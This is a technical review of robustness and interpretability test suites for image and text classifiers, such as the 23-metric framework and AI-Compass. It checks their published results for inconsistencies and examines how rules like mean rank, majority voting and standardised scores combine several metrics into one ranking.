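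## Two suites with neuron-level tests: the 23-metric framework and AI-Compass

Two suites include the neuron-level tests that Hesse and colleagues' comparison of 326 classifiers lacked. Guo and colleagues' framework runs them alongside robustness tests, and AI-Compass, from Zhu and colleagues, also scores interpretability. Some of the conclusions published for each suite conflict with its published numbers.

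### How the 23-metric framework works

Guo and colleagues consider accuracy under a single attack far too little to judge a defence by, though researchers often rely on it. In their framework, the tester supplies a trained network and a set of labelled images. A program attacks or corrupts the images, then computes data-oriented metrics, which describe the altered images, and model-oriented metrics, which describe the network's response to them. The framework dates from 2021, and the final version appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in May 2023.

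Half of the data-oriented metrics are types of neuron coverage. The others measure how visible the changes to the images are:

- Average distortion is the size of the change divided by the size of the original image, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ₚ / ‖*x*‖ₚ.
- Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look to people.
- Perturbation sensitivity distance divides each pixel's change by the standard deviation of the pixels around it, because people notice changes more easily on a smooth background. A change of 0.02 counts as 0.4 in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 0.1 in grass with a standard deviation of 0.2.

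Some model-oriented metrics need only the network's outputs. They include clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, corruption error and the network's confidence in its right and wrong answers. Others measure what Guo and colleagues call the model's structure: how far images lie from the boundary between classes, how quickly the loss changes under noise and how single neurons behave.

The metrics are not all independent. Two of them compare a defended network with the original: one counts the images the defence repairs, and the other counts the images it breaks. A third is the change in accuracy, which always equals the first count minus the second. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD repaired 1.7% of the images and broke 13.7%, so accuracy fell by 12.0 points. The separate counts are still useful, because a defence with a small net effect may have changed many answers.

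Some of the formulas don't match their descriptions. One metric is described as the network's average confidence in the wrong class after a successful attack, but its formula averages the probability of the correct class. The formula for white-box "adversarial accuracy" counts errors, while the reported results count correct answers. The undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 0.0 under three of the four white-box attacks, which according to the formula would mean that those attacks never succeeded.

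Another problem is that neuron uncertainty, one of the two neuron-level metrics for the model, can be high even when the network is certain of its answer. The metric is the variance of a neuron's output for each image, averaged over the images. If the neuron is a convolutional channel, it outputs a grid, so the variance is high whenever the channel responds strongly to one part of the image and weakly to the rest. A channel that detects a bird in one corner would therefore get a high uncertainty score.

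Guo and colleagues built the metrics into AISafety, an open-source platform with 15 attacks, 19 corruptions and 10 defences. It runs models in Docker, which packages a program with the software it needs, so the models can be written in different programming languages. The platform reports separate scores, and Guo and colleagues advise testers to choose metrics that suit their purpose. For example, they recommend the counts of repaired and broken images for comparing defences, and neuron sensitivity for adjusting a network's structure.

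### Checking the praise for TRADES

The main experiments compare an undefended network with several defended ones on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. One-step adversarial training creates its training images with FGSM, while PGD adversarial training uses PGD, a stronger attack that takes many steps. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises the network for giving different outputs for a clean image and an attacked copy.

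These are the percentages of images classified correctly before and during white-box attacks. The value of *p* specifies the distance measure that limits the attack.

| Data and defence | Clean | PGD, *p* = 1 | PGD, *p* = 2 | PGD, *p* = ∞ | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 93.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, one-step | 87.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 81.4 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 37.7 | 50.7 |
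| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 47.7 | 57.1 |
| SVHN, none | 94.7 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| SVHN, one-step | 94.8 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| SVHN, PGD | 92.7 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 89.5 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 51.8 | 44.1 |

TRADES comes first in only four of these eight white-box comparisons, although Guo and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust under "almost all adversarial attacks", both white-box and black-box. In one of those wins, it scores 10.4% against 10.2%, when guessing among ten classes would give 10%. On SVHN, the undefended network beats TRADES under two of the four attacks.

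TRADES does even worse in the black-box tests. It leads on both data sets under NATTACK, which searches for harmful changes by querying the network many times, but another defended network beats it in at least nine of the other ten comparisons. Some of these losses matter little. For example, when attackers prepare PGD images with *p* = ∞ on a different network, one-step training keeps 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, mostly because it starts at 87.0% and the attack barely lowers it.

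TRADES has a clear advantage on CIFAR-10 under the *p* = ∞ limit, but its lead disappears on SVHN if the attacker can choose between PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The model then has to classify an image correctly under both attacks, so accuracy can't exceed 44.1% for TRADES or 44.9% for PGD adversarial training.

The clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 may also be wrong. The table gives 85.8%, which is 7.6 points below the undefended network. Elsewhere Guo and colleagues report a loss of 13.6 points, with 2.4% of images newly classified correctly and 16.0% newly misclassified. That would put clean accuracy at 79.8%. The lower figure is more likely because TRADES scored 79.6% on the prepared PGD images with *p* = ∞. This is a drop of 0.2 points from 79.8% but 6.2 points from 85.8%, and the other two defended networks lost only 0.3 and 0.7 points on those images. If 79.8% is right, TRADES was the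 least accurate of these networks on clean images.

The results for *p* = 1 and *p* = 2 also need checking. For *p* = 1, all four CIFAR-10 networks score about 10%, although a successful attack should drive accuracy towards zero. The attack may have damaged the images so badly that each network gave nearly all of them the same label, which would produce about 10% accuracy because each class makes up a tenth of the data.

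For *p* = 2, the stated limit is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each one by the *p* = ∞ limit of 0.03 gives a *p* = 2 distance of 0.03 × √3072, or 1.66. The *p* = 2 attacker may move the image less than a third as far, yet reduces the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 37.7% for *p* = ∞. Concentrating the change on the most important pixels can help an attacker, but a difference this large suggests an error in the stated limit or the code. Guo and colleagues conclude from these tests that defences against one distance measure give little protection against others, which may be true, but the possible error makes these figures doubtful evidence for it.

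### When metrics disagree about robustness

The framework is meant to show what accuracy under attack misses, so disagreements between its metrics are especially interesting. One metric, empirical boundary distance, is supposed to be larger for more robust networks. On ImageNet, it is 35.2 for the undefended model and 18.1 for an adversarially trained one, even though the undefended model has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

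To calculate this distance, a program moves each image along several random directions until the network's label changes. It records the shortest distance for each image and averages these distances across the images. AutoAttack mostly searches for the direction in which a small change does the most harm, and a random direction will almost never be close to that one.

If the boundary were flat, the distance to it from a CIFAR-10 image in a random direction would typically be about 55 times the shortest distance, because the image has 3,072 values and √3072 is about 55. Both distances would then rank networks in the same order. Real boundaries are curved, so a region with the wrong label can be very close to an image in a few directions and far away in most others. The undefended ImageNet model could therefore tolerate random changes well and still fail under every deliberate attack.

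Clean accuracy may also affect the result. The formula doesn't specify whether an image that the network misclassifies before any perturbation counts as a distance of zero. If it does, the adversarially trained model would score lower because of its mistakes on clean images, which adversarial training usually makes more common.

Guo and colleagues recommend this metric for random noise, and it suits that purpose. They define a second version that counts the steps an iterative attack needs to turn an image into each of the other classes. The two versions rank the best CIFAR-10 defences in opposite orders.

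| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Distance in random directions | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 27.0 | 64.8 |
| PGD training | 37.6 | 74.9 |
| TRADES | 36.2 | 121.8 |

Each attack step changes a pixel value by up to 0.0005, so 121.8 steps can change it by at most 0.061 and 74.9 steps by 0.037. The step count is the right measure for an engineer worried about attackers. Both it and accuracy under PGD favour TRADES.

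Neuron sensitivity is the average change in a neuron's activation under attack. Guo and colleagues report that networks with higher accuracy under attack usually do better on the structural metrics, but that TRADES is weaker on neuron sensitivity than its accuracy would suggest. This could reflect a weakness that accuracy doesn't capture, or just a difference in scale, because the framework doesn't adjust the score for the size of a network's activations.

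### Coverage of the attacked images

The framework uses coverage to judge whether the attacked images test enough of the network. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, images from PGD with *p* = ∞ reached 95.3% of the sections in *k*-multisection coverage, compared with 71.8% for *p* = 2 and 50.9% for *p* = 1. Guo and colleagues conclude that *p* = ∞ attacks exercise more "paths" through a network.

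But if the *p* = 1 attack badly damaged the images, as their accuracy scores suggest, the network may have responded to them all in much the same way. Low coverage would then indicate that the test images lacked variety. This is useful to know about one faulty set of images, but it doesn't show that *p* = ∞ attacks are better tests in general.

Boundary coverage, which counts activations outside the training range, is harder to interpret when the networks differ. FGSM images reached 43.1% boundary coverage on the undefended network, 43.6% on the PGD-trained network and 29.6% on the TRADES network. The lower figure could mean that the images tested the TRADES network less thoroughly, or that TRADES kept activations within their normal range, which would be a sign of robustness. As a data-oriented metric, boundary coverage is supposed to describe the test images, but here it also depends on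 the defence.

### From ML-Compass to AI-Compass

The 23-metric framework has no interpretability tests. AI-Compass covers all three families. It extends ML-Compass, which Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *POSTER: ML-Compass*, presented in three pages at a computer security conference in Melbourne. AI-Compass has five modules:

| Module | What the tester does | Main scores |
|---|---|---|
| Basic metrics | Runs the network on ordinary test data | Accuracy, loss, precision and others |
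| Basic mutants | Repeats the test with altered data or labels | The same |
| Robustness | Attacks the network directly and through substitutes | Attack success rate |
| Interpretability | Makes attribution maps by several methods | Insertion and deletion scores |
| Neuron analysis | Removes growing shares of the parameters | Accuracy at each pruning rate |

The tester supplies a model and its training and test data, and chooses the pruning rates. In the main demonstration, Zhu and colleagues compare two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They score each classifier out of five on each module and plot the scores on a radar chart. ResNet-50 scores higher on every module except robustness.

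### The basic modules

ResNet-50 classified 79.3% of the unaltered images correctly and VGG-16 72.6%. AI-Compass lists 13 measures for each test, but many repeat each other. For example, precision appears under two names, and the list also includes the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision. On CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of test images, the true positive rate, recall and accuracy are equal.

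The true negative rate also follows directly from accuracy when the classes are the same size:

true negative rate = 1 − (1 − accuracy) / 99

ResNet-50's rate of 99.79% is less impressive than it looks, because one pruned network in the study had a rate of about 99.05% while getting 94% of the images wrong.

Some of the mutants give no new information. Shuffling the data left every score unchanged, as it must if only the order of the test images changes. The label-error test lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.3% to 71.3% and VGG-16's from 72.6% to 65.3%, in both cases to almost exactly nine tenths of the original. Replacing a tenth of the test labels with wrong ones would lower any classifier's accuracy by about this proportion, because a correct answer to a mislabelled image now counts as an error. The test therefore measures ordinary accuracy again, yet Zhu and colleagues use its result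 as the score for the whole module.

Adding noise reduced accuracy to 38.0% for ResNet-50 and 39.7% for VGG-16, reversing their ranking. ResNet-50 kept 48% of its original accuracy and VGG-16 kept 55%. Zhu and colleagues say the difference between the noisy scores is not statistically significant. But if they used all 10,000 test images, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% threshold. Changes in brightness and contrast made almost no difference to either network.

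The loss values point to a programming error. ResNet-50's average loss is 3.86, not far below the 4.61 (ln 100) that guessing evenly among 100 classes would give. At that loss, a network typically gives the correct class a probability of about 2%, which is hard to reconcile with 79% accuracy.

Applying softmax twice would explain it. Many programs include softmax in the loss calculation, so a developer who has already turned the outputs into probabilities ends up applying it again. With 100 classes, even a perfect, fully confident network would then have a loss of

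ln(e + 99) − 1 = 3.62

and a fully confident wrong answer would have a loss of 4.62. Every CIFAR-100 loss in the study lies between these values. If this is what happened, subtracting the reported loss from 4.62 gives the average probability of the correct class, which is about 0.76 for ResNet-50 and 0.71 for VGG-16.

### Robustness and the direction of transfer

The robustness module ran 11 attacks. The average white-box success rate was 92.8% on ResNet-50 and 91.4% on VGG-16, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 is more robust. Most of the difference comes from Carlini-Wagner, which succeeded 80.5% of the time on ResNet-50 and 68.2% on VGG-16. Without it, the averages are 94.0% and 93.7%. Carlini-Wagner should nearly always succeed on an undefended network if it has enough steps and no tight limit, so its low rates may reflect the attack's settings more than the networks' robustness.

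PGD alone fooled ResNet-50 on 99.99% of the attacked images, and a similar many-step attack fooled VGG-16 on 99.17%. Neither network has any useful robustness to these attacks, so their worst-case results leave almost nothing to compare.

The rows of the AI-Compass transfer table, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, are best read as the networks under attack, and the columns, those two networks and four others, as the networks on which attackers prepare the images. AI-Compass labels the rows "Test Model", and Zhu and colleagues write that VGG-16 has the lower success rates in the black-box tests, which matches the averages only under this reading. Many studies of transfer attacks use the opposite layout, which would change what the results mean.

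On that reading, the fairest comparison uses the four other networks as shared sources of attacks.

| Source of the attack images | Average success on ResNet-50 | Average success on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 70.1% | 61.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.3% | 55.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 63.6% | 58.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 47.8% | 44.1% |

VGG-16 does better with every source, by 7.4 points on average. The advantage isn't as consistent as Zhu and colleagues claim, because one attack, TI-FGSM, was more successful against VGG-16 with images from all four sources. If the rows were sources after all, the only direct comparison would favour ResNet-50. Images prepared on VGG-16 would have fooled ResNet-50 in 49.2% of cases, while images prepared on ResNet-50 would have fooled VGG-16 in 54.9%.

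### Interpretability: one winner for each score

AI-Compass applies nine attribution methods to each network and averages the results.

| Average over nine methods | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.1872 | 0.1451 | 1.29 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0321 | 0.0249 | 1.29 |

Zhu and colleagues write that ResNet-50 is more interpretable because it has the higher insertion score and the lower deletion score. Its insertion score is higher, but so is its deletion score, which means VGG-16 does better on deletion. The same is true for each of the nine methods as well as on average.

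A difference in confidence could produce this pattern, because a network that was 29% more confident throughout would score 29% higher on both measures. Confidence probably isn't the whole explanation, since the ratio would then be the same for every method, but it ranges from 1.12 to 1.75 for insertion and from 1.13 to 1.43 for deletion. The close match between the two averages is therefore partly luck.

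Other comparisons show a similar pattern. With the attribution method BIG, *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) reports insertion scores of 0.227 for VGG-16, 0.290 for ResNet-50 and 0.568 for MaxViT-T, a transformer. Their deletion scores are 0.037, 0.047 and 0.187, respectively. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better, so the two measures rank the three models in opposite orders, with MaxViT-T best on insertion and worst on deletion.

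Reporting confidence alongside the scores would help. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) does this for CIFAR-10. For its own method, the insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.589 on ResNet-50 and 0.545 on DenseNet-121, with average confidences of 0.81 and 0.74. Dividing by confidence gives 0.73 and 0.74, so ResNet-50 no longer scores higher.

Giving priority to insertion would be a weak defence of the AI-Compass verdict, because Picard and colleagues found that insertion depends on unfamiliar images even more than deletion does. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) treats insertion as the main score because deleting pixels creates such images. Zhu and colleagues don't make this argument, and count both scores in ResNet-50's favour.

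The same problem affects their choice of attribution methods. They single out AGI, BIG and the saliency map as performing relatively well and use them for the example heatmaps. These three have high insertion scores, but they also have the three worst deletion scores of the nine methods on both networks. Zhu and colleagues judge ResNet-50's heatmaps for a photograph of a malamute to be more concentrated, and take this as further evidence of interpretability. A concentrated map may be easier to read, but the network could be using evidence spread across the picture.

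It is also doubtful that the scores come from the CIFAR-100 networks. Four of ResNet-50's nine insertion scores, including 0.1136 for integrated gradients and 0.2272 for BIG, match to four decimal places the scores published with AttEXplore, an attribution method from an overlapping team. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues) used pretrained networks from torchvision, a software library whose standard classifiers were trained on ImageNet. A follow-up, *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), also tested ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images.

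Networks trained on different data are unlikely to agree so exactly. The interpretability scores for ResNet-50 therefore probably come from a network trained on ImageNet, while the accuracy and pruning results come from one with the same design trained on CIFAR-100. Image size also affects insertion and deletion scores, as *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* notes, and CIFAR-100 images are much smaller than ImageNet ones.

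### Redundancy depends on the pruning algorithm

For the neuron-level module, Zhu and colleagues removed between 35% and 50% of each network's parameters with four pruning algorithms: Taylor pruning, Optimal Brain Damage, Greg-2 and ASL. Greg-2 gradually increases a penalty on weights while the network continues to train, so the remaining weights can adapt. AI-Compass does not explain ASL, which is also a published algorithm.

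| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| 50% removed, Taylor | 5.5% | 71.8% |
| 50% removed, Optimal Brain Damage | 27.2% | 72.6% |
| 50% removed, ASL | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| 50% removed, Greg-2 | 77.9% | 70.9% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a larger share of parameters is critical in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16, and that its neurons are less redundant. The results from Taylor and Optimal Brain Damage alone support this. With Greg-2, however, the two networks keep almost the same share of their original accuracy, 98.2% for ResNet-50 and 97.7% for VGG-16. At least half of ResNet-50's parameters are therefore unnecessary for this task if the algorithm chooses well which ones to remove and the rest of the network can adapt.

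Because Greg-2 involves further training, its result shows how far an engineer could compress ResNet-50, not how much the original network depends on its parameters. Taylor and Optimal Brain Damage come closer to measuring that dependence, but they can remove the wrong parameters. ResNet-50's collapse under Taylor shows that the half selected for removal contained parameters the network needed, but removing a different half might have done less damage.

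The pruning rate also affects which algorithm looks better, so a test at a single rate could favor either one. At a rate of 35%, ResNet-50 still had 73.9% accuracy with Optimal Brain Damage and 62.6% with ASL. At 50%, ASL did better, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 27.2% for Optimal Brain Damage.

Zhu and colleagues link the difference between the networks to ResNet-50's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by comparing versions with and without the connections. The networks' sizes could also explain the difference. The standard ImageNet version of VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, of which about 124 million are in three fully connected layers at the end, while ResNet-50 has about 26 million in total. If the CIFAR-100 version of VGG-16 kept those large layers, an algorithm could remove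 half of the network's parameters while leaving most of the other layers untouched.

AI-Compass summarises basic performance with precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, averaged over the classes. This measure becomes misleading after pruning. When Taylor pruning removed 45% of ResNet-50's parameters, its accuracy fell to 30.6%, but its precision rose from 79.4% to 83.9%. A damaged network can have high precision if it puts most images into a few classes and predicts the others only when its confidence is very high.

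Suppose a network sorts 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 birds. It correctly labels ten cats and ten dogs and calls everything else a bird. Its precision is 100% for cats, 100% for dogs and 36% for birds, an average of 79%, although only 40% of its answers are correct.

AI-Compass also repeats its robustness and interpretability tests on the pruned networks, and this time it rates VGG-16 as more interpretable than ResNet-50, reversing its earlier result. ResNet-50's loss of confidence could explain this too. If the program did apply softmax twice, removing half the parameters with Optimal Brain Damage cut ResNet-50's average probability for the correct class from about 0.76 to 0.10, while VGG-16's stayed at about 0.70. A drop that large would lower ResNet-50's insertion score even if its maps still ranked the pixels correctly.

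The overall verdict also contradicts the neuron-level results. The score for this module is the highest pruning rate at which the network keeps its performance. Zhu and colleagues say that VGG-16 tolerates pruning better, yet they conclude in their summary that ResNet-50 wins every module except robustness.

### Text classifiers and object detectors

To show that AI-Compass works beyond image classification, Zhu and colleagues tested two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. TextCNN and AB-LSTM had almost equal accuracy, at 84.00% and 84.06%, but their attack results differed more.

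| Attack | Success on TextCNN | Success on AB-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.6% | 97.7% |
| I-FGSM | 85.8% | 75.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 86.5% | 48.9% |
| SINI-FGSM | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| PGD | 86.4% | 99.8% |
| Average | 84.9% | 83.4% |

AI-Compass scores robustness by the average across attacks, so it would rate AB-LSTM slightly above TextCNN. But AB-LSTM is easier to break with the most successful single attack. PGD alone leaves it classifying 0.2% of the attacked reviews correctly, while the most successful attack on TextCNN leaves 13.4%.

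AB-LSTM's results also suggest that some attacks didn't work properly. I-FGSM repeats FGSM over many steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, carrying over part of each earlier step. Both succeeded much less often than FGSM, which is a standard sign of gradient masking or faulty code. Zhu and colleagues instead describe AB-LSTM as having strong defences against some attacks.

They also compared two object detectors on COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes. Faster R-CNN had slightly better average precision, while RetinaNet had slightly better recall and was more robust. These tests show that the software can handle other tasks, but they don't show that its scores identify the better network.

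### Independent use

No independent team appears to have published a validation of either suite, or a study that uses ML-Compass or AI-Compass to choose a network. The 23-metric framework passed peer review, but reviewers rarely rerun experiments. To validate a suite, an independent team could plant known faults in some networks, such as reliance on a mark in the corner of the image, and check whether the suite distinguishes those networks from sound ones. Neither Guo and colleagues nor the AI-Compass team reports such a test.

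## Combining several scores into one ranking

A test suite gives each network several scores, but an engineer usually has to pick one network. If no network scores best on every measure, the choice depends on how the engineer combines the scores, and common methods can rank the same networks differently.

### Points out of five

Zhu and colleagues give the best network on each AI-Compass module 5 points and score the others in proportion:

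points = 5 × (network's score) / (best score)

For insertion, where higher is better, ResNet-50 has the better score, 0.1872, and gets 5 points. VGG-16 scores 0.1451, so it gets 5 × 0.1451/0.1872 = 3.88 points. For deletion, where lower is better, the tester inverts the fraction and divides the best score by the model's score. VGG-16 has the better score, 0.0249 against 0.0321, so it gets 5 points and ResNet-50 gets 5 × 0.0249/0.0321 = 3.88.

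The points also depend on how the tester states a result. The white-box attacks succeeded on 92.77% of images for ResNet-50 and 91.39% for VGG-16, which gives ResNet-50 4.93 points. If the tester instead reports the share of images that survived the attacks, the results are 7.23% and 8.61%, and ResNet-50 gets 4.20 points. The gap is 1.38 percentage points in both cases, but it is a much larger fraction of the survival rates than of the success rates.

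These choices can change which model ranks first. The totals below cover four of the five modules, leaving out the neuron module because its result depends on the pruning algorithm. On each of the two basic modules, ResNet-50 gets 5 points and VGG-16 gets 4.58.

| Measures for interpretability and robustness | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, attack success | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Insertion, survival | 19.2 | 18.0 |
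| Deletion, attack success | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Deletion, survival | 18.1 | 19.2 |

Zhu and colleagues don't add up the points. On their radar chart, each axis is a spoke and a line joins the scores into a shape. Readers may judge the networks by the size of these shapes, but the area depends on the order of the spokes:

area = ½ sin(360°/*n*) × (*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₂*s*₃ + … + *s*ₙ*s*₁)

If a network scores 5 on two of a radar chart's five axes and 1 on the other three, the area of its shape is 76% larger when the two strong axes are next to each other than when they are apart. A developer can therefore make a network look better by choosing the order of the axes, as well as by choosing the measures and how to express them.

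### Mean rank

Another rule ranks the networks on each axis and averages the ranks. This avoids the problem of units, since only the order on each axis counts. But adding a third network can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose A beats B on three of five axes, which gives A an average rank of 1.4 and B 1.6. A developer then enters C, which scores below both on those three axes and between them on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks ahead of A.

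| Axis | Order without C | Order with C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B | A, B, C |
| Corruption robustness | A, B | A, B, C |
| Calibration | A, B | A, B, C |
| Adversarial robustness | B, A | B, C, A |
| Object focus | B, A | B, C, A |

Without C, the mean rank is 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so A leads. Adding C worsens A's mean rank to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6, so B leads. C is worse than B on every axis, so nobody would choose it. B's developer could cause this reversal on purpose by entering a slightly weakened copy of B.

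Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in results from HELM, a suite that scores language models on several measures. They averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, running time and answer length on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On high-school world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude-3-Opus lost a place for speed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Mean win rate, a common rule for ranking language models, gives the same order as mean rank and so has the same problem.

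Hesse and colleagues rejected mean rank for their 326 classifiers partly because ranks from different papers would not be comparable. They also object that ranks don't show the size of a difference, since two networks one place apart may have nearly equal or very different scores.

### Majority votes and Arrow's theorem

Comparing networks two at a time keeps a third network from affecting the result for any pair. The network that scores better on more axes wins the pair. But the results may form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as happened with three language models on formal logic.

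| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Running time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Answer length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched combinations of models and measures.

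The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based only on rankings can avoid all such problems. With three or more networks and two or more axes, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every axis ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each axis orders those two.
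- No single axis always decides the result.

Mean rank violates the second condition, and majority voting sometimes fails to give a consistent ranking. According to *Metritocracy* (2025), Zhang and Hardt in 2024 proved a version of the theorem for benchmarks. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) quotes an earlier warning by Mersmann and colleagues that the choice of rule is "crucial and at the same time highly subjective".

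Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but the rankings from real measures may be single-peaked, in which case majority voting always gives a consistent result if the number of measures is odd. Rankings are single-peaked if the tester can place the models in a line so that each measure ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 ranks first on speed, and another version of GPT-4, which sits between them on the line, ranks first on answer length. The middle model beats each of the others by two votes to one.

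Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 40.9% of them, the rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects. But four of the six measures were versions of accuracy, which tend to agree. With three accuracy measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, it did so 80.84% of the time. Joint testing is most useful when its axes measure different things, but that is also when majority voting is more likely to fail. A developer can also win votes by adding several versions of a favourable measure.

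If the votes form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues advise testers to look for a model that beats all the others. If there isn't one, they advise reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 data sets from OpenML, an online collection, majority voting gave a full ranking for 40 and a clear winner for another 21. For 18 of the remaining 19, it gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

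### Standardised scores

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the networks. Hesse and colleagues avoid it by using the size of each score as well. Their QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) measures how far a network is from the average one:

QUBA = Σ *w*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the network's score on axis *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that axis, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation across the 326 classifiers after dropping the top and bottom 10% of scores. For calibration error and size, the sign is reversed because lower is better. By default, the three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the other four axes 1 each. If later researchers keep the published means and standard deviations, adding a new network can't change the order of two old ones.

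In a combined ranking, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. The long training recipe that Hesse and colleagues tested raised adversarial robustness by 3.2 standard deviations, but lowered corruption robustness by 1.9 and domain robustness by 1.4. These changes almost cancel out in the robustness part of the QUBA score, even though the adversarial gain mostly disappears under stronger attacks.

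The combined score also doesn't limit how much one axis can contribute. Hiera-B-Plus ranks second of the 326 networks with a score of 1.03, mainly because its class balance is 0.93, compared with an average of 0.78. Without that axis, it would score about 0.1. CLIP-L/14 ranks 243rd with −0.65, mainly because it has 427 million parameters, compared with an average of 55 million. Without the size axis, it would score about 0.95.

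Developers may be able to raise a network's QUBA score without changing any of its answers. Class balance depends partly on how much average confidence varies between classes. Dividing all of a network's outputs by a large constant lowers its confidence on every input, so its confidence varies less and its class balance improves. Its calibration gets worse, but the gain in class balance may outweigh the loss in calibration. Hiera-B-Plus has nearly three times the average calibration error, so low confidence may explain part of its high class balance.

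To test the score's stability, Hesse and colleagues picked 100 of the networks at random, calculated new means and standard deviations from them, and ranked all 326 again. They did this five times. The average rank correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.97.

This test is weaker than it seems. Changing the mean of an axis shifts every network's score by the same amount, so only the standard deviations can affect the ranking, and these should be similar across samples of 100 from the same collection. The test also kept the axes and weights fixed, although the CLIP-L/14 example shows that dropping one axis can matter a great deal. A high correlation across 326 networks doesn't establish the order of the top five, whose scores range only from 0.94 to 1.08. Hesse and colleagues separately show which networks rank highest when one group of axes counts double.

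### An average of five reliability scores

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, average five scores that each run from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy is the share of ordinary test images classified correctly.
- Shift robustness is accuracy on three kinds of changed data, divided by ordinary accuracy and averaged.
- Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the four attacks in AutoAttack, divided by ordinary accuracy.
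- Calibration is 1 minus the average calibration error divided by 0.5.
- Detection is the average AUC of four methods for spotting images that have nothing to do with the task.

Corso and colleagues apply their combined score to 234 published models and 287 of their own. The models identify animals in photographs from wildlife cameras, land use in satellite images, or cancer in tissue samples. Corso and colleagues say the weights should depend on the application, but they use equal weights throughout.

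With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 counts the same on every axis. If a developer reduces the average calibration error from 0.15 to 0.05, the calibration score rises by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.04. Accuracy would have to rise by 20 percentage points to have the same effect, if the other four scores stayed the same. Temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant, can improve calibration without changing any answers, and it raised the overall score in the study.

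Dividing by ordinary accuracy can also raise a model's overall score when the model gets worse. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% on ordinary images, 60% on changed ones and 20% under attack. Its first three scores are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1.80. If its ordinary accuracy falls to 70% and nothing else changes, the scores become 0.70, 0.86 and 0.29, which add up to 1.84.

Combining models into an ensemble improved the overall score by 0.12 on average across the three tasks. Fine-tuning large pretrained models and altering the training images each improved it by about 0.08. These figures compare the best model of each type with the best ordinary model, so a type with more models had more chances to produce a high score.

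Corso and colleagues found that most pairs of axes were only weakly related. After they removed the average differences between types of training, most values of *R*², the share of variation in one score that another explains, were below 0.2. But an *R*² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, so this result is consistent with some of the moderate correlations that Hesse and colleagues found.

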